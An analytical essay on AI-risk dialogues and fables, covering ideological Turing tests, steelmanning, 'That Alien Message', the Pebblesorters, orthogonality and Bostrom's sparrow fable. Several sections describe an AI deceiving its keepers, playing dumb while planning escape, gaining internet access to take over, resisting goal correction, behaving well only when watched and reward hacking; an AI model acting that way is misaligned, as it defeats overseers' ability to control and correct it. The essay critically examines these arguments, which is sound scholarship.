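Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed a check of this kind, which he called an ideological Turing test, on Econlib (2011). The liberal economist Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, while conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan offered to bet against him. Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians.

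The judges themselves hold the view being imitated, so they should be hard to fool. A judge guessing at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so an impostor who gets only about a sixth of the votes is indistinguishable from someone who really holds the view.

Most people who have run the test since then have used written entries, which judges mark as real or fake. Suppose the judges believe a share r of the genuine entries and a share f of the fake ones. If half the entries are fake, the judges' accuracy is (r + (1 − f))/2, which equals one half whenever r = f. An impostor therefore passes by convincing judges as often as genuine holders do, even if that is only 40% of the time. Convincing 80% of the judges is unremarkable if genuine entries also convince 80%.

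Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried a quick version of the ideological Turing test by writing liberal arguments on his blog. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He added that it wasn't a true test because readers already knew he was a libertarian. Readers of an invented dialogue also usually know which side the author is on.

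Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, ran contests in which she hid the contestants' names. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the first had fifteen participants, some atheists and some Christians. Each answered four questions as an atheist and four as a Christian. *Christian Round Winners* reports the verdicts of 93 Christian judges on the Christian answers. Libresco's own entry convinced 78% of them, more than any real Christian's did, while one sincere Christian convinced only 30%. On average, the eight Christians convinced 58.5% of the judges and the six atheists 49.3%, excluding one contestant she listed as both. The formula gives an accuracy of about 55% from these averages, slightly better than guessing. Libresco became a Catholic the following year, so she may not have been a typical atheist.

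The judges relied on some poor clues. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco recalls that one Catholic did very well as a fake atheist because many atheist judges thought no Christian would enjoy a certain webcomic. She blamed her dull questions and wrote stranger ones for the second year. In that year's Christian round, according to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012), the top three entries were all by real Christians and convinced 85% to 88% of the Christian judges, while the best atheist impostor convinced 68%. Impostors did well again the next year. According to Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), 42% of atheist judges rated one Catholic's entry "very likely atheist," against 28% for the highest-scoring real atheist.

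With so few writers in each contest, one gifted mimic can change the result. A deeper problem, raised by a commenter on Libresco's article, is that genuine Christians in such a contest also want the judges to believe them, so they may write what a typical Christian would say. An atheist then only has to imitate that typical answer, which is probably easier than imitating how a Christian would otherwise write.

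In 2019, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran the test on many more people for Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words explaining why they were Democrats or Republicans, and told half of them to lie. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and could earn up to $4 for telling real from fake. The readers did no better than chance, even on statements about their own party. Strong partisans were as good at faking as moderates. But a statistical model got about 70% right, so the fakes did differ from the real ones in ways that people missed.

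For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people to write arguments, 100 from each side of disputes about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer gave three reasons for their own view and three that an opponent might give. Other participants then rated how strongly they agreed with each reason, without judging whether its writer was sincere. A writer passed if people on the other side agreed with the imitation at least as much as with reasons written by their own side. Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, a guide to the method, gives pass rates of 54% to 71%. Brand and colleagues found that writers who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

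These results may overstate how easy it is to write a convincing opponent, because the tasks were easy. Americans often hear what Democrats and Republicans think, and nobody could ask the writers a follow-up question, as Caplan's judges could have done. Libresco wrote in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (Patheos, 2012) that she wanted to replace the essays with chat logs. The topic may also matter. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people did badly at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law.

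Writing for the other side can also change the writer. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue for their own or the opposite position on issues such as abortion, either in a chat or in writing alone. Judges decided who had argued better and who was pretending. People who wrote for the opposite side moved toward it by 0.91 standard deviations, and some of that change lasted for weeks. They also felt warmer toward their opponents, but this had faded by the follow-up. Only 52 people were in the writing groups, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. How well the judges thought people had performed didn't predict how much they changed. So an author who works hard on a skeptic's lines might come to like skeptics better and still write one that real skeptics wouldn't recognize as one of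 their own.

None of these contests was about AI risk, but the method would suit it. An author could mix an invented skeptic's speeches with paragraphs by real skeptics, remove the names and ask other skeptics to find the fakes. Forecasters with opposing views on AI risk have tried a related method, adversarial collaboration, in which both sides work out together why they disagree.

### Real opponents or the best ones

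Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, thinks that people should normally try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests and should steelman only occasionally. Bensinger (2022) argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* that what a person believes is a question of fact. Someone who replaces the belief with a better one gets that fact wrong and makes it harder for the person to notice the original mistake. He dislikes the word "charity" because it blurs being friendly to people with being accurate about them. He also doesn't care whether anyone can copy an opponent's jargon.

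Suppose a skeptic says that language models can't have goals because they only predict text. A charitable author might replace this with the more interesting argument that learning to predict text gives a model little reason to plan years ahead, so dangerous goals would have to come from some further kind of training. Refuting that argument doesn't answer the original skeptic, who may still think that prediction and goals are incompatible.

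Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments others have steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, finds that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his views. Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison." He recommended trying to pass the other person's ideological Turing test whenever they might have a good argument. It seems fair to hold the skeptics in Yudkowsky's own dialogues to that standard.

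Aikin and Casey call misplaced generosity "the iron man." In their example, the Republican politician Eric Cantor told a television interviewer that Ronald Reagan had never raised taxes, which was false. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates had fallen over Reagan's time in office as a whole. This was a much better claim, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made the interviewer look as if she had dishonestly attacked a straw man when she had been right. Aikin and Casey also think some arguments are too hopeless to be worth repairing.

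Zack M. Davis, who also writes the dialogues with the optimist called Simplicia, thinks Bensinger has it backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis (2024) says he usually wants to know about the world, not about other people's pictures of it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't mind. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they speak, because he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. If a critic's argument is flawed but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he learns about that weakness by repairing the argument, not by refuting the original. He quotes Steven Kaas's 2008 advice to fight not only an opponent's argument but also "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse." Programmers make the same kind of repair whenever they accept a colleague's suggestion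 with changes.

Davis concedes that people who think they are steelmanning an argument sometimes make it worse, and that asking them to restate the original is then the right response. But he thinks this is seldom necessary in good conversations.

A commenter on Davis's article suggested that steelmanning is best for positions and the ideological Turing test for people. This distinction suits invented dialogues because the choice of skeptic should depend on what the author wants to show. An author arguing that advanced AI is dangerous has to answer the best objection, even if hardly anyone makes it, because an unpopular objection can still be correct. If the claim is that skeptics are confused, the author has to portray skeptics who actually exist. An author who wants to show both may need two skeptical characters.

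### Four questions for the dialogues and fables

The disputes over fair opponents supply two questions to ask of each text, and the earlier warnings about fictional evidence and disanalogies supply two more:

1. Would a real holder of the view recognize the skeptic?
2. Does the skeptic make the best available objection?
3. Does the ending, or something the reader knows and the characters don't, decide the matter?
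4. Does the likeness the argument depends on hold for AI?

Without a blind test, real skeptics' reactions to the piece are the best evidence of whether they would recognize their views in the character. This evidence is biased because the people who comment on an essay are those who cared enough to finish it. Their comments can also contain objections that the author missed.

Here is a made-up fable to try the questions on. An inspector warns a mayor that the town's dam may fail. The mayor replies that it has held for thirty years, and the inspector says that the lake will be higher this spring than ever before. In April the dam bursts. The dam stands for the methods that keep AI systems under control, the lake's height for the systems' capability, and the mayor for people who are reassured by good behavior so far.

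Some people reason like the mayor and would recognize their own views in him, but the skeptical engineer from earlier would not. She would tell the town to let the lake rise a meter at a time, measure the leaks and open the gates if they got worse. The inspector's reply to the mayor doesn't address this plan. To answer her, he would have to argue that the dam will give no warning before it fails, or that nobody will be able to open the gates in time.

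The dam's collapse in April isn't evidence of anything, since the author could as easily have written a dry spring. Without it, the inspector still has a stronger argument than the mayor, because thirty years of holding at low water is weak evidence that the dam will hold at high water. But most readers guess from the first line that a dam in a fable will burst, so they take the mayor for a fool before he speaks, much as modern readers take Galileo's Simplicio for one because they know that the Earth moves.

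The likeness to AI is weaker than it looks, so while the fable gives us a reason to be less calm than the mayor, it doesn't justify being as sure as the inspector. He can be confident because he knows how the force of the water depends on its depth. The force of still water on each meter of a vertical wall is ½ρgh², where ρ is the water's density, g is the strength of gravity and h is the depth, so doubling the depth quadruples the force. Nobody has a formula like this for how the chance of misbehavior changes as an AI system becomes more capable. It might rise faster than the square, or slower, or even fall.

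## "That Alien Message" and other stories about a faster mind

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is one of the few fables about AI with enough numbers for a reader to check. He wrote it partly for people who had told him there is a limit to what anyone can deduce about the world from a finite amount of data.

### Stars that blink in binary

The story takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every 1.005 seconds, each getting brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The changes look evenly spaced only from Earth, so something has timed the light from stars all over the galaxy to arrive there at regular intervals. Most people interpret the brightening and dimming as the ones and zeros of a message. A few respected thinkers warn that calling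 it a message assumes too much about the cause.

The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats after 512 groups, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide. After about seven weeks and 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, the stars stop. Scientists then work on the grid for ten years, and two theories remain. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells update according to fixed rules. Teachers show gifted students the first 32 rows and check how well their ideas predict the other 224, to guard against theories that only fit what their inventors have already seen.

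A second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton. It shows the same objects, slightly moved, because the grids are frames of a film arriving at one per decade. The third grid gives the first information about acceleration and leads to a major correction to the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

Thousands of years later, people make out tentacled aliens who move objects around and make signs. The aliens are trying to teach humanity the word "rock." People conclude that the aliens aren't very bright, that our universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer, and that it would be wise to play dumb while planning a way out. After a million years the aliens explain how to reply. Humans talk them into granting internet access, read their physics papers and solve their version of protein folding. Then humans trick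 an alien into mixing some vials that came in the mail, which produces self-assembling machines. The aliens never suspect anything during these events, which take three days of their time and half a billion years of ours.

In "That Alien Message," the humans stand for an AI and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky reveals this late in the story, after readers have spent most of it on the AI's side. One reader gave up three quarters of the way through and returned only after someone else's comment mentioned a twist.

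Half a billion years is about 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> days, and dividing by three gives a speed ratio of roughly sixty billion. One alien second lasts about 1,900 years on Earth. The decade between grids is 5 milliseconds of alien time, and the million-year wait for instructions on how to reply is less than nine minutes. Yudkowsky allows thirty alien minutes for studying the aliens and gaining internet access, and five more for learning their network protocols. Altogether, this takes less than an hour. He doesn't itemize the rest of the three days, but it includes laboratory work, a delivery and the mixing of the vials. These all happen at alien speed, so people on Earth have to wait for them.

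### The argument in the plot

Taken out of the story, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI could think so much faster than its keepers that it would have years to plan between one of their sentences and the next.
2. It could also think better than they do, and so understand them far better than they understand it.
3. It could work out the physics of their world and the psychology of its keepers from very little data.
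4. It would have aims that its keepers would thwart if they knew about them.
5. So keepers who give it even a narrow channel to the outside world could lose control before they noticed anything wrong.

The claims about speed, quality of thought and data are independent. A mind could think fast but only moderately well, or think brilliantly but have little evidence. The story doesn't separate these claims because its humans have all three advantages.

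The story's premise about the AI's aims is easy to miss. Because humans play the AI, the reader gives it a human wish to survive and be free. One early reader thought that real humans in this position would happily cooperate with their simulators. Another answered that our long-term safety would require control over the machine we were running on. Both were reasoning about people, and their reasoning applies to an AI only if its training gives it similar drives. The general argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on might supply the premise, but the story doesn't make that argument. A commenter on *That Alien Message: The Animation*, a 2024 film version, called the story a poor analogy for AI risk but a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why a vastly superhuman AI would be dangerous if misaligned.

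The ending is fictional evidence, and readers had a counterexample in Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, in which scientists also try to decode a message from the stars but fail.

On quality of thought, Yudkowsky relies mostly on the large supply of Einsteins, though he later wrote a story about chess to convey gaps in skill. A better thinker can also need less data. Suppose one reasoner eliminates half the remaining hypotheses with each observation and another eliminates a quarter. To get from a billion hypotheses to one, the better reasoner needs 30 observations and the other needs about 72. This advantage stays at a factor of about 2.4 however many hypotheses there are at the start. The better reasoner can't improve much either, because, as Yudkowsky points out, one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

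The skeptics in the story are the aliens' own rationalists, whose only line is that there is a bound on how much information one can extract from sensory data. Yudkowsky agrees, but complains that people hear "bounded" and imagine a modest bound. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is bounded but still too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone from it.

Yudkowsky's measure of the true bound is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of reasoning that no real computer could carry out. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each a starting weight of about 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler hypotheses start out more probable. It then updates the weights as data comes in. Yudkowsky argues that the civilization in his story falls far short of this ideal, and that Einstein fell much further short.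 He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to it. But he also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. If it saw a bent blade of grass, it might need only one frame.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined that claim about the apple. The physicist grants that a few pictures reveal a good deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its middle move further than marks near its edge, and some vanish around one side while others appear on the opposite side. This is enough to guess that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. Three equally spaced frames also give one estimate of acceleration, (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/Δt², where the y's are the apple's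 heights and Δt is the time between frames. A fourth frame is needed to check whether the acceleration is constant, and by the twentieth there is little left to learn about the fall.

Knowing that apples accelerate downward is a long way from knowing Newton's law of gravity, under which any two masses attract each other. Suppose the webcam sees two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a meter apart. The pull between them is

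F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10<sup>−11</sup>)(0.1)²/(0.5)² ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons.

Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> meters per second squared, so in ten seconds each apple would move about a billionth of a meter toward the other. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in the division.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. The camera shows two apples falling side by side without getting any closer, which looks like evidence against attraction between masses. Henry Cavendish measured such a pull between two balls in the 1790s, but he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out drafts.

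The AI could still think of Newton's law. But to explain the fall with it, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as the apple lies outside the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. General relativity would be even harder to infer. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. Astronomers distinguished the two theories by a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and by the bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse.

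The same point can be made in Solomonoff's terms. After seeing data D, the odds between two hypotheses are

P(h₁|D)/P(h₂|D) ≈ 2<sup>ℓ₂ − ℓ₁</sup> × P(D|h₁)/P(D|h₂).

If both theories predict the same pixels, the last fraction is 1. The odds then depend only on which program is shorter, so more frames of the same apple won't change them.

titotal's reading of the claim is somewhat stronger than Yudkowsky's words. Yudkowsky wrote that relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, while titotal takes this to mean a fairly high probability. titotal's reason is that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, so what matters is whether the AI knows enough to use them. This seems fair. An AI with relativity somewhere on a list of a million possibilities can't do much with it.

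In the best reply, a reader questioned whether Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's. The reader argued that Einstein's equations are short for a mind familiar with curved geometry, and that titotal was confusing the theory that is easiest to state with the one that is easiest to compute. titotal conceded that relativity was the simplest explanation for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for someone with three frames. The reader didn't defend the three-frame claim, and remarked that Yudkowsky sometimes says more than his larger point requires.

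Another reader argued that a few images should contain more than enough data to infer the basic laws of physics, since the images can hold megabytes and the laws might fit into a kilobyte of code. Somebody replied that a hypothesis also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple before it can predict a single pixel, and that this description would take far more bits than the laws. An AI looking for the shortest total program might therefore settle on stranger laws that produce the picture more directly.

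At the end of the article, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. Readers replied that even a fake apple is evidence that somebody has seen apples. That is true, but that conclusion is much vaguer than a law of physics.

I would be surprised if the claim about the apple could be rescued in any form that would worry a keeper.

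The frames contain plenty of bits, but hardly any of them depend on how gravity works. Yudkowsky had stated this limit himself when he wrote that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

The plot depends on a weaker claim than the one about the apple, though. The people in the story have a planet, laboratories and thousands of years of science to draw on when they guess at alien physics. Several early readers complained that a newly built AI would have none of these. Another replied that an AI able to read the internet would have all of our accumulated knowledge, so the comparison roughly holds. That reply has held up, because today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. titotal also expected any real advanced AI to have far more evidence than two or three frames.

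One reader of the story asked for a test, such as giving a limited version of Solomonoff induction a few frames and seeing what it produced. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI were capable enough to play this game, people would either have solved alignment already or be about to die. But the reader had meant something much weaker than a full AI, and Yudkowsky's answer doesn't work for a system like that.

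People have tried the decoding on a small scale. In 2022, *Contest: An Alien Message* gave LessWrong readers two weeks to work out what had produced a file of unexplained binary data. They took two days. The file was a list of numbers in a standard computer format, generated by a short rule that multiplied and subtracted earlier numbers. One participant was disappointed that the encoding was so ordinary. The contest is some evidence that clever people can find a short rule quickly when the data contains everything the rule produced, but a film of an apple contains only a small part of what the laws of physics produce.

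### Slow motion without a plot

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had been explaining AI risk to people for about twelve years when he wrote *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* (2022). He had noticed that people ask for a story of how AI goes wrong, think of a way to prevent that particular story, and then stop worrying. So he began instead by telling them that transistors switch about ten million times faster than brain cells fire, and then showed them slow-motion footage of people on a station platform. He suggested that we would look like plants or rocks to a fast AI.

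Critch had tried this on about thirty people, showing the video to half of them. He thought those who saw it spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. This was his impression from conversations, not a controlled experiment.

The footage greatly understates the gap he describes. One commenter calculated that the film, shot at 1,300 frames per second and played back at 50, was slowed 26 times. At ten million times, a one-second gesture would take nearly four months to watch. The ten-million figure is also doubtful. It comes from dividing a processor's billion cycles a second by a neuron's hundred or so firings, but an AI needs a vast number of transistor operations to produce one thought. A commenter who found ten million implausible thought that a hundred was entirely possible and that most of the argument would survive. At that rate, an AI would get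 300 days of thinking time in three days. A reader can therefore easily vary the speed, as Dennett recommended, but would have to rework the plot to do so in Yudkowsky's story.

Other commenters objected that thinking a hundred times faster doesn't make anything else happen a hundred times faster. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a drone moving at a hundred times its usual speed would need ten thousand times the energy. Critch's defenders replied that a fast AI could hold thousands of conversations at once and hire people to do the physical work. One reader worried that the video would make people imagine an AI as a human with more time, when it might think quite differently from us. *That Alien Message* makes this mistake even easier, since its AI consists of humans.

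### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI set AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task by themselves, on the Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of the most famous problems in mathematics and concerns whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once had an answer 88 hours after the first ones started. They proved that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. Another model spent 17 more hours turning the proof into a form a computer could check.

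Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours did about a century of nonstop work. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens, which are chunks of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. If all the agents ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, perhaps ten times as fast as a person talks. That is far below Critch's factor of ten million and the story's sixty billion, so the number of agents contributed far more than the speed of each one. In this respect the agents resemble Yudkowsky's Earth, which is a whole civilization rather than a single mind.

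The run also supports the story's implication that the keepers cannot follow everything the faster minds do. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 700 years to read everything the agents wrote. OpenAI monitored and isolated the agents, but no human team could have read all of that text as it appeared. People still steered the work by giving different groups different versions of the problem, moving agents over from other problems when a related proof succeeded, and passing useful ideas between groups.

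The agents had plenty of data, since they could search a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their approach to years of work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that together they blow up, but their construction needed a force that wasn't smooth. Scientific American reports that the proof also followed a method similar to one used by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on related equations. OpenAI denies having seen their work. In any case, a proof follows from definitions and needs no observations, so it can't show how much physics an AI could infer from a webcam.

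The run also provides little evidence about hostile aims. The agents solved the problem that OpenAI gave them, as well-meaning agents would, but the humans in Yudkowsky's story also did what their teachers asked while learning the word "rock."

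## The pebble sorters and the sparrows: fables about arbitrary goals and building too soon

The humans who play the AI in "That Alien Message" want to survive and be free, and Yudkowsky never explains why an AI would want the same. Another of his stories from 2008, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, is entirely about what an AI would want. It describes the Pebblesorters, a species whose only passion is piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They think the only good reason to eat, mate or hold a job is that it helps them sort pebbles.

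### The rule behind the heaps

The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct. They like heaps of 7, 13, 23 and 29 pebbles, and they scatter heaps of 8 or 9. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more of that size. Educated Pebblesorters slowly turned against 91, and in the end people scattered even Biko's original heap, which he had made from 91 different gemstones.

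The correct heaps all contain a prime number of pebbles, but none of the characters knows this rule. Biko's 91 fails because it is 7 × 13. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Since 19 × 103 = 1,957, the disputed number isn't prime. The Pebblesorters find the display persuasive without knowing why. At least one reader didn't notice the primes either until another commenter mentioned them.

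Now the Pebblesorters are about to build self-improving AIs. A group called the Heap Relativists warns that an AI might decide heaps of 8 are correct, and wants bombs strapped to all the computers. Most Pebblesorters find this absurd, because they are sure a mind the size of a planet would see at a glance which heaps are correct. Even if Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they say, it would have noticed the mistake and rewritten its goal. They also point out that better-educated civilizations agree about more heaps, while their nearest animal relatives, the Pebpanzees, manage only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally a stupid 9. The story ends with the question of why that trend would break.

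Biko's AI would see at a glance that 91 is 7 × 13, but it would have no reason to care, because its goal is heaps of 91 and changing that goal would lead to fewer of them. The trend comes from creatures that already wanted prime heaps and got better at arithmetic. An AI could be even better at arithmetic without wanting prime heaps. The narrator suggests that the creatures' desire for them may have begun as an accident of sexual selection.

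The Relativists are right about the danger, but they wrongly think opinion turned against heaps of 91 only because fashions change. The number 91 was never prime, so the Pebblesorters made real progress by their own standard when they rejected it. Yudkowsky gives each side something true to say, unlike most writers who invent opponents.

One reader wrote a sequel in which a young researcher works out the rule and builds an AI that follows it perfectly. The Pebblesorters have always said that only heaps matter, and the AI turns the last surviving Relativist's body into part of a heap of 300,007 as the Relativist looks on.

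### Any mind, any goal

Most Pebblesorters reject what Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, on the other. Nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a system with very little intelligence couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

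Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His main argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar point in a story about birds that count the stones in their nests.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is older. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The goal could come from well-meaning programmers who made a mistake. The AI also resists correction, because an agent whose top goal is X has no reason to switch to Y if switching would lead to less X. The same reasoning applies to Biko's AI. Bostrom also found some comfort in it, because a superintelligence that started out friendly would want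 to stay friendly.

The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom points out in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply we could easily give a superintelligence a goal of our choosing. It also doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is.

### Whether the story argues for the thesis

*General purpose intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis, aims only to make people argue for their instinct that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality, instead of taking it for granted. The pebble story serves that aim well. Someone who trusts a future AI to be kind because educated societies have become kinder is reasoning like a Pebblesorter, from personal certainty and a trend among similar minds.

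However, we laugh at the Pebblesorters because we already assume that no clever outsider would care about heaps. One reader called the story "a bit of a straw man," since the Pebblesorters don't even try to justify sorting pebbles, while serious moral thinkers do offer reasons. Dennett advises varying the details of a story like this. If the species cared about pulling strangers out of burning houses and expected a wise AI to do so too, its argument would have the same structure, but many readers would find the hope less silly. The story therefore assumes its thesis about morality.

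The fable provides evidence for the thesis about heaps because the reader is an example of someone who understands the Pebblesorters' standard better than they do and isn't motivated by it. As one commenter pointed out, you can tell that a heap of 8 pebbles is incorrect, but you aren't going to devote your life to building prime heaps.

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. Yudkowsky's choice of primes answers this well. Whether a number is prime is an objective fact that any competent mind can discover, yet knowing it doesn't make us want to build heaps. The realist therefore also needs moral internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges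 an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström defends Bostrom's view but takes this possibility seriously. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he says it would require the right combination of realism, internalism and cognitivism, the view that moral statements can be true or false. All three are contested. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward realism and 41% toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

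Dung's reply works even if both views are true. Internalism, he argues, is about what counts as a genuine moral judgment and doesn't predict how a machine will behave. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers, say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would be just as dangerous. Bostrom similarly answers that even if a fully rational agent must be moved by moral facts, a machine could plan brilliantly without being fully rational in that sense.

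Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say people expect to lose control of AI because they imagine a mind like ours but better, and minds like ours can ask whether their goals are any good. A person raised to count grains of sand might think it over and stop. The orthogonality thesis is about skill at reaching a given goal, which a chess program has even though it is not a threat. Dung answers that a paperclip maximizer might well be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. This is plausible if the AI has a fixed final goal. Häggström also relies on stable final goals, and admits that this makes his defense a little circular.

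Another objection accepts the thesis but disputes how likely very capable systems are to lack morality. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations may be connected to learning to respond to evidence. If so, most systems that became very capable would also acquire some morality. The pebble story doesn't address this, because its AI programmers combine algorithms at random until something intelligent emerges. Real developers train their models on human writing, which is full of moral judgments. Whether a model comes to care about those judgments, as well as understand them, depends on its training.

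### An owl for the sparrows

The Pebblesorters think they don't need to work on their AI's goals at all. In "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows," which opens Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the sparrows think this work can wait.

A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, imagines how easy life would be with an owl to help them, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. Pastus, an elder, proposes sending scouts to find an abandoned owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful, one-eyed sparrow, objects. He thinks the flock should learn how to tame owls before it brings one home. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds extremely difficult and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off to search, except for two or three birds who stay behind to work on taming. They soon find it as difficult as Pastus said,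 especially with no owl to practice on. Bostrom writes that nobody knows how the story ends, and dedicates *Superintelligence* to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

The sparrows stand for humanity, the owl for superintelligence, and the birds who stay behind for researchers working on how to control it. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so Bostrom had no ending to report, and by leaving it out he avoids presenting an invented outcome as evidence. But readers know that owls eat small birds, so most will assume that the owl eats the sparrows.

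Pastus makes the developers' case weakly. He wants to put off taming because it is difficult, but a better reason to wait is that people learn to control a thing faster once they have it. Bostrom comes close to this point when he mentions that the birds have no owl to practice on, but he treats the lack of an owl as bad luck for Scronkfinkle's side and never has Pastus use it as an argument.

The fable is least like AI in where the owl's drives come from. An owl is born with a hunter's drives, like the puppy that killed the cat, whereas an AI gets any drives it has from its makers' training. Bostrom himself wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence's original motivations would be up to its designers to specify.

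Dung describes how this works in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get the highest possible score from a reward function, a rule its trainers supply. The trainers can choose almost any rule, and the rule seems to determine the system's goal. Real machines therefore give the orthogonality thesis some support, at least for simple tasks. But the rule doesn't always reward what the trainers want. Some systems trained on video games have learned to go in circles forever, collecting points without playing the game as intended.

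A closer fable would have the sparrows breed owls for many generations, keeping the ones that behaved gently in the nest. That flock would have a far better chance than Pastus's, but its owls might be gentle only while sparrows were watching. Davis's dialogues featuring the optimist Simplicia have as a main subject how often training gives models the goals their makers intended. Scronkfinkle's advice to work on taming is still sensible in this version, but the reader can no longer be sure what the owl will do.

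### A dragon that eats a hundred thousand people a day

Nine years before the sparrows, Bostrom used another fable to argue for hurrying. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, which the Journal of Medical Ethics published in 2005, a dragon the size of a mountain demands a daily tribute of human lives, which rises over the centuries from ten thousand to a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and spends his energy hunting a tiger that killed one farmer. When engineers finally work out how to build a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales, their petition gets lost.

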